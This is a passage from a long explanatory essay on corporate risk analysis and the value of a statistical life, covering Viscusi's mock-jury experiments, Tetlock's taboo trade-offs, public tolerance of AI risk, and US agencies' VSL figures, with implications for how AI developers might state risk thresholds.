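The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The banned words are fairly convincing evidence that fear of litigation affected what GM's employees wrote, but not that it ended the company's risk analysis. Nobody outside GM knows whether the 2007 review included an estimate of deaths, and a company that feared lawsuits would have had good reason to keep such an estimate out of its files. Viscusi cites no manager who said that the company gave up these studies because of *Anderson* or *Moseley*. The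 investigation also described habits that can be explained without lawsuits, since people in large organisations avoid responsibility for many reasons. One was the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but nobody intended to do it.

The five cases out of ten are also weaker evidence than they look. One of them is Grimshaw, in which the trial judge kept the Pinto memo from the jury. The list also includes only enormous awards. To tell whether a risk analysis makes such an award more likely, one would need to know how often companies with such an analysis won at trial, or lost and paid an ordinary amount.

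### Viscusi's experiments

An experiment can isolate the effect of the analysis. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi 2000) describes one in which 489 jury-eligible adults each read one version of a story about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main versions, the manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the design for $40 million ($400 per car, or $4 million per death avoided), but had decided against it. Participants learned that courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since corrected the design. They then read standard jury instructions and answered whether they would add punitive damages, and how much.

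In one version the company had done no analysis. It thought there might be some risk but didn't believe it was significant, and the car had one of the best safety records in its class. In another the company had compared costs and benefits, valuing each life at the $800,000 that courts awarded. In a third it had used $3 million, the value NHTSA used at the time. The new design would have cost $4 million per death avoided, so neither value justified it.

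In a follow-up with 206 more participants, Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, used two further versions to test whether the presentation of the analysis made a difference. In one, a staff engineer had done the analysis but the company never used it. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led it to reinforce doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money.

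| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per life | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: analysis done but not used | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: analysis used and its purpose explained | 76% | $1 million |

So the company that valued lives most highly, and followed the regulator's practice, paid ten times as much as the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand. If the company values a life at $3 million, jurors who want to punish it will choose an amount well above that.

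Viscusi's summaries are less consistent about how often participants awarded punitive damages. The working paper's abstract reports that analysis made awards more frequent, while his 2015 article reports no change. Neither suggests that a careful analysis protected the company.

In another version without an analysis, the safer design cost only $1 million per death avoided, so it was worth adopting by NHTSA's own value. Of the participants who read this version, 92% wanted punitive damages, compared with 85% when the cost was $4 million, and the median award was the same. Whether the safer design was worth its cost made little difference to participants' decisions.

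Explaining the analysis helped, but only enough to bring the median back to where it would have been with no analysis. Viscusi also tested better instructions. Economists have proposed setting total damages at the harm divided by the chance of being caught, so a company that would escape nine times out of ten would pay ten times the harm. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi (2000) asked 353 people to apply such formulas to a series of cases, and only a small minority got the right answer. Many dropped the formula when they learned what the plaintiff's lawyer had asked for or what other juries had awarded. Model instructions tested in the 2002 article worked no better.

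### What the critics dispute

Robert MacCoun, a psychologist who studies juries, accepted Viscusi's results but questioned his explanation, which was hindsight bias. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replied that hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable an event was once you know it happened. To detect it, a researcher has to compare people who know the outcome with people who don't, and everyone in Viscusi's study knew. Viscusi also did not show that the participants who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggested that some explanations for the results pointed to a clash between the values of risk analysts and ordinary ideas about blame.

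The companies in the scenarios differed in what they knew as well as in whether they had priced a life. The company without an analysis didn't believe the risk was significant, whereas the companies with one expected ten deaths and went ahead. Punitive damages depend largely on what the defendant knew, so participants who raised the award from $1 million to $3.5 million may have been applying the law. This can't explain the increase from $3.5 million to $10 million, since both of those companies knew the same thing. Anchoring is the better explanation for that increase, and it is hard to defend on any view of blame.

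Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, made the point about values with another of Viscusi's experiments. An airline had declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. The expected loss was always $1,500, but the scenarios ranged from a 1-in-10 chance of $15,000 in damage to a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that killed 290 people. In Viscusi's view nobody should have awarded punitive damages, because the repair cost more than the expected loss. Yet 84% of participants did, and the share rose to about 95% when people died. Feigenson suggested that jurors may expect a company to take a precaution unless its cost is out of all proportion to the risk, and $2,000 is not far above $1,500. He also pointed out that 69% of the judges who considered the crash with 290 deaths awarded punitive damages, so doing so may not be a mistake.

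Lempert, a law professor and sociologist, made a related objection to an earlier study by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (1999), he argued that punitive damages exist mainly to punish immoral conduct and only secondarily to produce the right amount of safety. He added that even as a way to manage risk, they may be too rare, because many people with good claims never sue, or settle for less than their loss.

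Unlike jurors in a trial, Viscusi's participants decided alone, and both MacCoun and Lempert thought that discussion might correct some errors. That is plausible for hindsight bias, but discussion probably wouldn't have helped the company. In other experiments that Feigenson reviews, mock juries gave larger and more variable punitive awards after deliberating than their members had favoured individually.

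Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, considered the wider programme of research that included Viscusi's work and objected that the mock cases were very short, favoured the plaintiff, and left out things a real defendant would offer, such as its own proposal for damages. Exxon had paid for much of this research while appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Vidmar and Lempert mentioned the funding but argued that the work should be judged on its merits.

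Vidmar also compared the experiments with court records. Juries in Florida's state courts awarded punitive damages in about 23 cases a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of those cases concerned defective products. In a study of 74 American counties that Feigenson cites, juries awarded punitive damages in 8.6% of the product cases that plaintiffs won, far below the 85% among Viscusi's participants. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Viscusi's participants read about a company that had knowingly or carelessly left a fatal flaw in a car, and most real product cases are less dramatic. Even so, the 85% is not a reliable forecast of what a jury will do.

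Viscusi responds to the doubts about realism by arguing that the same thing happens in actual trials, citing *Anderson* and *Jimenez*. He answers the argument about values by appealing to negligence law, under which a company is not at fault for leaving out a precaution that costs more than it is worth. He thinks it would be odd for the law to judge a design by weighing costs against benefits but punish the company for doing the same. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2000), he adds that judges made fewer errors than jurors. Viscusi and Hastie called Lempert's account of their research "confusing and incorrect" in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* (2002).

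The appeal to negligence law is a good reply to anyone who thinks the analysis itself is immoral, but a weaker one to a juror who accepts weighing cost against safety and thinks the company should have spent more on safety than the formula required. The most reliable findings from the experiments are that a sound analysis did little or nothing to protect the company and that quoting a higher value of life made things worse. The sizes of the awards are much less reliable, and so are any conclusions drawn from them about how often real juries would do the same.

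### Legal protection for risk analysis

If companies avoid thinking about risk because the record might hurt them in court, one solution is to restrict how that record can be used as evidence. Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour for companies that follow the procedures federal agencies use for their own regulations and value lives at the Department of Transportation's VSL. If such an analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could present it in its defence, but a plaintiff could not introduce it as evidence of callousness. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company left it out anyway, the company would get no protection. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with the department, which would review and approve them.

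The proposal is less lenient towards companies than it may sound. Ivey's memo would not have qualified, because it valued each fatality at $200,000. An honest analysis of the ignition switch would not have qualified either, if it had predicted even the 13 deaths that GM admitted.

The rule's weak point is that it sets the value of a life but lets the company estimate how many lives are at stake. A company could therefore earn protection by predicting too few deaths. Review by the department would help if its staff knew enough to catch a low estimate. Viscusi's own results suggest another problem. A defendant that used its right to present the analysis would show the jury a high value of life, which is what produced the $10 million median, so most defendants might prefer not to present it.

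Taylor (1993), in *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*, had earlier made a broader proposal, which would let manufacturers withhold the results of safety tests whenever a plaintiff sought punitive damages. It would extend a privilege, recognised by some federal courts, that let organisations withhold candid criticism of their own conduct. Punitive damages generally require proof that the manufacturer knew of the defect, so without this protection a manufacturer can reduce its exposure to them by not testing its products.

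Taylor's privilege would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, but it could also let companies hide important evidence of what they knew. In the Grimshaw trial, the best evidence that Ford knew of the danger came from its own crash tests. Under the privilege, Ford might have kept those tests from the plaintiffs, and it would be hard to distinguish a company that had tested its product, found it deadly and sold it anyway from one that had made an honest mistake. Viscusi's safe harbour at least requires the company's decision to have been defensible.

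### What this could mean for AI developers

Families have begun to sue AI companies over deaths. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a companion chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to go ahead. That August, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old made similar allegations about ChatGPT in a California court. Neither family's claims depend on the company having written down a number of deaths it would tolerate. How a court would treat such a number can only be inferred, mostly from the car cases.

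Plaintiffs in American civil cases can demand internal documents that bear on their claims. An AI developer might have to hand over test results, risk assessments, emails about a release date and records of safeguards it considered and rejected. Confidential legal advice is usually exempt, but sending a lawyer a copy of an engineer's estimate does not make the estimate legal advice.

If someone died in an accident involving Heron, the invented AI model, plaintiffs could use its developer's forecast of 0.15 deaths in the first year as Grimshaw's lawyers used the crash tests, to show that the company knew people might die. If they also found a sentence valuing a life at $13 million, their case would closely resemble the version of Viscusi's story in which the company fared worst with mock jurors.

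Jurors might treat a risk threshold differently, because it puts no price on a life. A developer that set a limit in advance, tested against it and stayed within it could also present this as evidence of care. Plaintiffs would answer that the company had decided how many people it was willing to kill. None of the experiments described here tested such a threshold, so it is unclear which argument jurors would find more persuasive. A developer that released a model after exceeding its own limit would be in a far worse position than one that had never set a limit, and a cautious lawyer might advise against setting one for that reason alone.

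A judge might also keep a number from the jury. The Grimshaw judge excluded the Pinto memo, and another judge might decide that a limit on mass-casualty attacks is irrelevant to a case about a single suicide.

Leaving the number out would give a developer only limited protection. AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results, and Anthropic publicly rates some of its risks in words. A company with such records would struggle to claim that it did not know its product could do harm. By not writing a figure, it mainly avoids giving jurors a number to anchor on and giving lawyers a sentence to read aloud.

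Viscusi's safe harbour would be difficult to extend to AI developers because it relies on a regulator with an established method of estimating deaths. Developers could use the official VSL, but they would have no official way to estimate how many deaths to multiply it by.

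## Experiments on trading lives for money

Viscusi's mock jurors judged a company that had carefully put a price on lives at least as harshly as one that had never done the calculation, and often more harshly. A theory from the psychologist Philip Tetlock could explain this. He thinks people regard some things as sacred and condemn anyone who weighs them against money, however carefully.

### Sacred values

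*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare it with anything ordinary. Life, love, honour and justice are typical examples. Exchanging one of these for money is a taboo trade-off, while choosing between two sacred things, such as one life and another, is a tragic trade-off. The definition concerns what people say they value, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that people's choices may imply a finite value for something they call priceless.

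Tetlock and colleagues argue that comparing a sacred value with something else is morally damaging, not just difficult, as it is with apples and oranges. In their view, a parent who has calculated a child's worth in dollars has already failed as a parent, whatever the figure. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, relate this to the rules that people follow in different relationships. Families look after their children without charging them, citizens get one vote each, and shoppers pay the market price. A trade-off becomes taboo when someone applies the market rule to a relationship governed by one of the other rules.

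According to the theory, people who observe a taboo trade-off feel moral outrage. They think the person who made it is cruel or irrational, become angry, and want to punish both that person and anyone who lets the offence pass. People who have merely considered such a trade feel tainted and try to make up for it, which Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing. Both reactions should be stronger the longer someone considered the trade, even if they eventually rejected it.

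In their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students, recruited from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994, to judge various purchases on seven-point scales. Ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, had an average outrage score of 2.68. Taboo purchases, such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan, scored 4.48. The students could also volunteer to campaign against legalising the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were keener to help if they had just read the list of taboo purchases, which fits the idea of cleansing. Libertarians were hardly bothered by any of the purchases, although there were only 12 of them.

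### The hospital administrator

The second experiment is closer to a company's position. Its 228 participants read about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital and must decide whether Johnny, a five-year-old, gets a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1 million, which the hospital could otherwise spend on needs such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and a six-year-old boy needs it just as badly.

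Tetlock and colleagues also varied how Robert decided and what he chose. He either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it "after much time, thought, and contemplation". He then either saved Johnny or did not. This gave eight versions of the story, and each participant read one. Participants rated the decision on scales such as moral to immoral, which the researchers combined into an outrage score from 1 to 7. Participants also said whether Robert should lose his job, whether they would end a friendship with him, and whether they would volunteer for an organ-donation campaign.

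| Robert's choice | Outrage after a quick decision | Outrage after long deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1 million for other uses | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought worse of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between a child and money, but better of him for it when he was choosing between two children. When the choice involved money, they were most outraged (5.71) if he thought for a long time and then kept the money, and least outraged (1.51) if he saved Johnny at once. Nearly everyone wanted him to save Johnny, but if he did so only after long thought, the outrage score was still about 3.4.

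Participants' different reactions to Robert saving Johnny quickly and saving him slowly are better evidence for the theory than their anger at him for keeping the money. The transplant cost $1 million at a time when US car-safety regulators valued a life at about $3 million, and most people would spend more on a particular sick child than on a statistical one. A cost-benefit analyst would therefore have told Robert to save Johnny, so participants may have been angry simply because he made a bad choice. An analyst might even have criticised him for finding such an easy decision difficult. A $50 million treatment would have separated the two explanations better, because a cost-benefit analysis would then have favoured keeping the money.

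Participants who read the taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for the organ-donation campaign than those who read the tragic version (4.88 against 4.06). Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as moral cleansing, but allow that the story may simply have made the need for medical resources seem more urgent. Both versions mention the shortage of donors, so that probably isn't the whole explanation.

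### Turning a taboo trade-off into a tragic one

If Robert kept the $1 million and used it to buy equipment that saved three other patients, he could describe his decision as a choice between saving three lives and saving one. It would then become a tragic trade-off, even though the hospital's budget had not changed. A car company could similarly reply that the money for a safer fuel tank would save more people if spent on better brakes.

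Some ways of describing a taboo trade-off seem to soften people's judgments of it. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with such a trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, in Scientific American, reports that people are more willing to sell their organs when told that this is the only way to save lives. In Viscusi's follow-up, fewer mock jurors wanted to punish the company once it had explained the purpose of its analysis.

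"Reframing" is a slightly misleading word for some of this. Someone who learns that the $1 million would save three other patients has learned a new fact, and can reasonably judge Robert less harshly because of it. The description is deceptive only if the three patients don't exist or the hospital would have spent the money on salaries. Companies have particular difficulty making this argument, because whatever they don't spend on safety may become profit.

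Many people also keep objecting after their stated reasons no longer apply. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about Tetlock's research, describes surveys in which 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoption rights. They worried that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that there might be better solutions. Opposition fell to 60% when Tetlock asked them to imagine that the poor received vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that every alternative had failed. About a third of the opponents changed their minds, and the rest either had other reasons, did not believe in the imaginary safeguards, or objected to the trade itself.

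### How firm the refusals are

The psychologist Jonathan Baron and his colleagues have studied much the same thing under the name of protected values, which people say they would not give up for any benefit. *What's bad is easy* treats the two lines of research as complementary. Tetlock asks when people see a trade as forbidden, and his typical case is a request to put a dollar value on something like freedom. A person with a protected value may find such a request upsetting but easy to answer. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner compared taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs in two experiments and found that decisions that caused more negative emotion were not always more difficult. They argue that sacred values can make a decision easier because they rule out one of the options.

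People with protected values often object about as strongly to a small violation as to a large one, a tendency that Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues call quantity insensitivity in *Attending to Moral Values*. A company might therefore win little approval by choosing a low number, because people who think that no death is acceptable may be nearly as angry about a limit of one death as about a limit of fifty.

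A Dutch study put a price on the aversion itself. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, asked people to choose between health insurance policies that differed in the monthly premium and in how many patients would die from inadequate coverage. They analysed the answers of 708 people, who made 14 choices each, and fitted a formula that gives every policy a score:

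score = −0.0268 × (extra deaths, in thousands) − 0.0467 × (extra premium, in euros a month) − penalty

People are more likely to choose a policy with a higher score. The penalty lowers a policy's score only if the policy has more deaths and a lower premium than the alternative. It is 0.9458 if the premium is below its current level, and 0.4308 if the premium is above that level but below the alternative's. Paying more to save lives carries no penalty, because people don't consider that taboo.

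In an example from the study, Policy A cuts the premium by €5 and leads to 5,000 more deaths, while Policy B raises the premium by €15 and leads to 10,000 fewer. Without the penalty, A would score 0.10 and B −0.43, and the model would predict that 63% of people choose A. The penalty lowers A's score to −0.85 and the predicted share to 40%.

The larger penalty is worth about €20 a month, or as much as roughly 35,000 additional deaths. Taken literally, this means the average respondent minded the kind of trade far more than the number of deaths. It might also be another case of quantity insensitivity, in which respondents noticed that one policy was cheaper and deadlier but gave little thought to how much deadlier it was.

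Smeele and colleagues found large differences between people. One group cared mostly about cost and would have paid only about €7 a month to avoid the larger taboo. Another would have paid €38. Its members were more likely to be non-religious and to stress care and compassion, so "sacred" here need not mean religious. In a second experiment, about organ transplants, they found no significant aversion across the sample as a whole, which suggests that the effect also varies by setting.

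Some refusals may also be tactical, since a negotiator can gain by calling something sacred. The negotiation researcher Leigh Thompson, quoted by Gibson in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, goes further and thinks that truly sacred values cannot exist because everyone "has their price". That goes too far, because it follows from her definition of a utility function and not from watching people negotiate. Outrage may also be partly a public performance, since Tetlock's theory predicts that people will punish those who fail to condemn an offence. A politician or commentator who reads about a company's acceptable number of deaths therefore has a reason to denounce it loudly, whether or not they are privately angry. Participants answering a questionnaire have much less reason to perform, so a public outcry could be louder than the experiments suggest.

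### How much risk from AI the public accepts

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey of 933 Australians reported in Noetel (2026), *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, which summarises the questions without quoting them. In the survey, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

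These answers are hard to reconcile. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would give each person a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, the same as taking 30,000 flights. If the half who did not refuse the 1% risk accepted it, then at least 44% of the sample both demanded aviation-level safety and accepted a far greater risk. They probably didn't calculate the risks, and answered this way because "as safe as flying" sounds reasonable and 1% sounds small.

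The two questions differ in too many ways to show that mentioning benefits made people more tolerant. A fair test would hold the risk fixed and change only the benefits, but Noetel reports no version of the 1% question without them.

The refusals are also informative, because this was more a tragic trade-off than a taboo one. The benefit was mostly longer lives, with no mention of profits. If the catastrophe killed everyone and the average person had 40 years left to live, a 1% risk would shorten lives by an average of 0.4 years, against a gain of 20. Half of the respondents still said no. They may have doubted the promised benefits, cared about future generations, or thought that nobody has the right to take such a gamble on behalf of others. These are sensible reasons, and an AI company that defended its risk threshold by pointing to future cures would face the same objections.

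The delay question shows that people will choose between two explicit, nonzero risks. But they were choosing whether to give up time for safety, and nobody considers a trade in that direction taboo.

American pollsters have mostly avoided numbers. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults (Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points). The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that most did not support developing human-level AI until someone proves it safe and controllable. Three quarters wanted strong regulation, like the oversight of medicines, rather than industry self-regulation. But regulators approve medicines that they know will seriously harm a few patients,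 so someone who wants AI regulated like medicines has not asked for zero risk.

Believing that AI is extremely dangerous does not by itself make people angry about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

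### From the hospital to an AI company

Under Tetlock's theory, a company has good reason to expect anger if it publishes a sum of money for which it would let people die. It is much less clear how people would react to a risk threshold, which doesn't mention money. Heron's limit of 1 in 100,000 a year could look like a trade of lives for money if people think of the developer's revenue, or of lives for lives if they think of the 50 patients a year whom doctors might save with Heron's help. In the second case, the hospital experiment suggests that long and visible deliberation would count in the developer's favour. However, the participants in that experiment were judging an administrator with no personal stake in the money.

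AI researchers already quote alarming probabilities in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that a 10% "p(doom)", an insider's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster, can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane or a drug. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if humanity lost control of a superintelligence "most people could die". Readers can take such a statement as a warning, without inferring that the speaker would accept those deaths. But a company that put the same probability in its release policy would be declaring that it intended to go ahead despite the risk.

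The hospital experiment didn't test whether a vague limit avoids the anger, because every taboo version of the story stated the $1 million. Other sources offer some support for the idea that it does. Fiske and Tetlock's definition of a taboo trade-off refers to an explicit comparison, and Scientific American reports that talk of "costs and benefits" and "analysis" appears to hide the taboo. A company that writes of "acceptable residual risk" is using similar language.

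Tetlock also studied politicians who admitted to a trade-off over abortion. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, the more fully politicians explained the considerations on both sides, the less their own supporters trusted them, and the explanations didn't win over opponents either. Only deeply ambivalent people preferred the fuller explanation. A company with firm supporters and firm critics might conclude that it should deny any trade-off, although explaining it might work better if the public were mostly undecided.

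But in Tetlock's theory, outrage depends on what observers believe the decision-maker considered, so vague wording protects a company only as long as people don't suspect it of making a calculation. The jurors who kept repeating that "they knew" after the *Moseley* trial reached that conclusion without GM publishing an acceptable number of deaths. Similarly, if an AI developer's safety framework discusses mass-casualty weapons for dozens of pages and the company releases its model anyway, a reader can infer that it weighed those deaths against something. Under the theory, leaving out the number might do little to prevent outrage, and the visible deliberation could even increase it.

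Vagueness also attracts a different criticism. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, so AI companies can use the vocabulary of safety engineering for thresholds that nobody can verify, which gives them only "a veneer of safety". The paper draws on the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought risk analysis had to account for how the public values risks. Stelling and colleagues looked for signs of this in AI companies' safety frameworks. For at least one developer, they found no evidence that it had consulted the public or sought regulators' guidance on how much risk to tolerate. In Noetel's survey, only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, even though hardly any of those companies had published a number that people could object to.

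## The price US agencies put on a life

US government agencies openly weigh lives against money, usually without being condemned for it. The US Department of Transportation, for example, lists its value of a statistical life (VSL) for every year since 2012 on its website. But three times since 2003, a change in how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts lives has caused an outcry.

### How economists estimate it

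In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life at what the victim would have earned, according to the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*. The $200,000 in the Pinto memo dates from that period. This method leaves out most of what makes people want to stay alive, and it puts almost no value on a retired person's life. Economists now look for situations where people trade money for a small change in their own risk of death.

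Most estimates come from wages. A dangerous job should pay more than a safe one that is otherwise similar, and the difference shows what workers want in return for the risk. Data on 126,225 full-time American workers in 2008 give a fairly typical result. After allowing for education, experience, occupation and other factors, each additional death per 100,000 workers a year went with about 3.95 cents more pay per hour. Over a working year of 2,000 hours that is $79. A group of 100,000 workers who each accept this extra risk would together earn

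$0.0395 × 2,000 × 100,000 = $7.9 million

more per year, and on average one of them would die as a result. The VSL is therefore $7.9 million.

The difficult part is estimating the 3.95 cents, because jobs differ in many ways that no dataset records, and some of these affect pay. The form of the equation also matters, since the same data give $9.9 million if the analyst assumes that risk raises pay by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed sum.

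Valuing lives by the extra pay workers get for risk also assumes that they know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. Mexican immigrants in the United States work in jobs with above-average death rates, yet researchers have found no evidence that they earn extra for the risk. This method would therefore value their lives at zero, though it seems much more likely that they had few alternatives or didn't know the danger. The Center for Progressive Reform, which is critical of cost-benefit analysis, points out that union members get much more extra pay for risk than other workers. It argues that economists who favour the lower non-union figure are making a value judgment that few outsiders would notice.

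Surveys avoid some of these problems, because researchers can describe a risk exactly and question people without jobs. But respondents don't have to pay what they offer, and they often fail to offer proportionately more for a larger reduction in risk. Suppose someone offers $1,000 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and the same amount to reduce it by 2 in 10,000. The first answer gives a VSL of $10 million and the second gives $5 million.

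An agency then has to choose among the studies. In 2013 the Department of Transportation found 15 wage studies that used a new, more complete census of workplace deaths. It averaged nine of them and got $9.14 million in 2012 dollars. It left out four because they covered only certain groups or measured risk poorly, and two because their results, $21.65 million and $36.17 million, were "implausibly high". Including those two would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The department was probably right to be suspicious of them, but its judgment of what was plausible greatly affected the result. Viscusi, who ran the mock-jury experiments, co-wrote six of the nine studies and was one of the five experts who advised the department.

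When a study contained several estimates, the department generally used the one its author seemed to prefer. Viscusi later found, in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, that researchers' preferred estimates are more biased than the full set they report. After he corrected for the bias, the average was $8.1 million across all the estimates and $3.5 million across the preferred ones.

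### The current figures

| Agency | Current VSL | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | For analyses with a base year of 2025 |
| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | $14.1 million | For risks in 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million |
| EPA | $7.4 million in 2006 dollars | Analysts update it to the year of the analysis |

The Department of Transportation has raised its figure by 56% since 2012 without any new studies. Each year the department multiplies the old figure by the growth in prices and in real earnings, assuming that people who become 1% richer will pay 1% more for safety.

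HHS uses much the same method. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) also gives a value of $611,000 for each year of life, for measures that extend lives by a known amount. HHS calculates this by dividing its main figure for a life, $14.1 million, by the 23.1 years that a 40-year-old can expect to live once future years are discounted at 3%. The range around the main figure is wide enough that a rule costing $10 million per death avoided would pass at $14.1 million but fail at $6.6 million.

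EPA's figure is the oldest. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2024) trace it to studies from between 1974 and 1991 in *Revisiting EPA's Value per Statistical Life*. EPA (2024) acknowledges in its guidelines that some of its data are dated and may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income". Adjusted for inflation, the figure is about $11.7 million.

EPA and the Department of Transportation each use a single value for everyone, regardless of age or income. This departs from the theory, since rich people would pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk. The department cites "policy reasons" for ignoring such differences, and publishing a lower figure for the poor would probably cause a public outcry.

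### From deaths to decisions

In 2024 EPA tightened its limit on fine particles (soot and other specks small enough to lodge deep in the lungs) from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. According to the press release, quoted in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026), EPA expected the change to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032, with as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. These figures imply a cost of about $600 million, or roughly $130,000 per death avoided at the top of EPA's range, which is less than even the Pinto memo's $200,000.

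The Clean Air Act forbids EPA to consider costs when it sets this kind of limit, so the agency used the figures only to justify its decision publicly. The Trump administration later asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limit. The court refused and also rejected challenges from business groups and Republican states, as Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports.

Cost-benefit calculations can also lead an agency to reject a rule. In 2011 the car-safety regulator, NHTSA, turned down a petition to require lap-and-shoulder belts on large school buses, in effect telling parents that the lives saved would be too expensive. It published its estimate that the belts would save about two lives a year and prevent about 1,900 injuries, nearly all of them minor or moderate, at a cost of $183 million to $252 million. NHTSA converts injuries into fractions of a death. On the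 Department of Transportation's present scale a minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death, so preventing 1,900 of them would count as preventing roughly six more deaths. NHTSA calculated that the belts would cost $23 million to $36 million for each death or equivalent avoided, when its VSL was about $6 million.

NHTSA also argued that if belts made buses more expensive, school districts might run fewer of them, and children would travel in more dangerous ways. The agency thought this could cause 10 to 19 additional deaths a year. In Tetlock's terms, the argument turned a taboo trade-off into a tragic one, in which lives are weighed against other lives. In 2015 NHTSA's administrator, Mark Rosekind, reversed the agency's position and called for belts on every school bus, but he did not propose a federal rule.

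Agencies sometimes adopt a rule whose cost per life saved exceeds the VSL. In 2014 NHTSA required rear-view cameras in new cars at a cost of roughly $16 million to $26 million per death or equivalent avoided, well above its VSL of about $9 million. Congress had ordered a rule on rear visibility in 2008, in a law named after a two-year-old boy whose father had accidentally backed over him. The Department of Transportation tells its analysts that the VSL does not separate justified rules from unjustified ones. Courts can be stricter about cost-benefit analysis. In 2022 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) restricted cords on window coverings, which can strangle children, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down because of flaws in the analysis, according to Power 107's *Federal agency strikes Biden-era value of children's lives*.

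### Older people at a discount

By early 2003, EPA's analyses of air-pollution proposals included an alternative estimate that valued the life of a person over 70 at $2.3 million and that of a younger adult at $3.7 million. The 37% discount came from a British survey. Most of the people saved by cleaner air are old, so the discount made pollution controls look much less valuable. Opponents called it the "senior death discount", groups representing older people protested, and in May EPA's administrator, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would not use it to make decisions. That year the White House budget office told agencies not to vary the VSL by age. Agencies still follow this guidance, which the Congressional Research Service summarises.

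Some evidence supported the discount. In one set of wage estimates, the VSL peaks at $7.8 million at age 46 and falls by about a third, to $5.1 million, at age 62. But the same estimates give only $3.3 million at age 18, so using them consistently would mean valuing teenagers less than people near retirement, which nobody proposed. The estimates also don't cover people over 62, the group the dispute was about.

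*A Tale of the Tails* criticises both discounts for older people and premiums for children. The CPSC later adopted a premium for children in its 2024 guidance, which valued people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the agency withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026, partly because it feared that courts would overturn rules that relied on it. The Toy Association, a trade group, had called the value of a child's life "incalculable" while opposing the higher figure.

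### A smaller figure at EPA

The second dispute began in July 2008, when the Associated Press reported that the value EPA assigned to a life had fallen by nearly $1 million in five years. Critics accused the Bush administration of devaluing life to avoid regulating. EPA had lowered the figure, but it had done so four years earlier and only in its air office.

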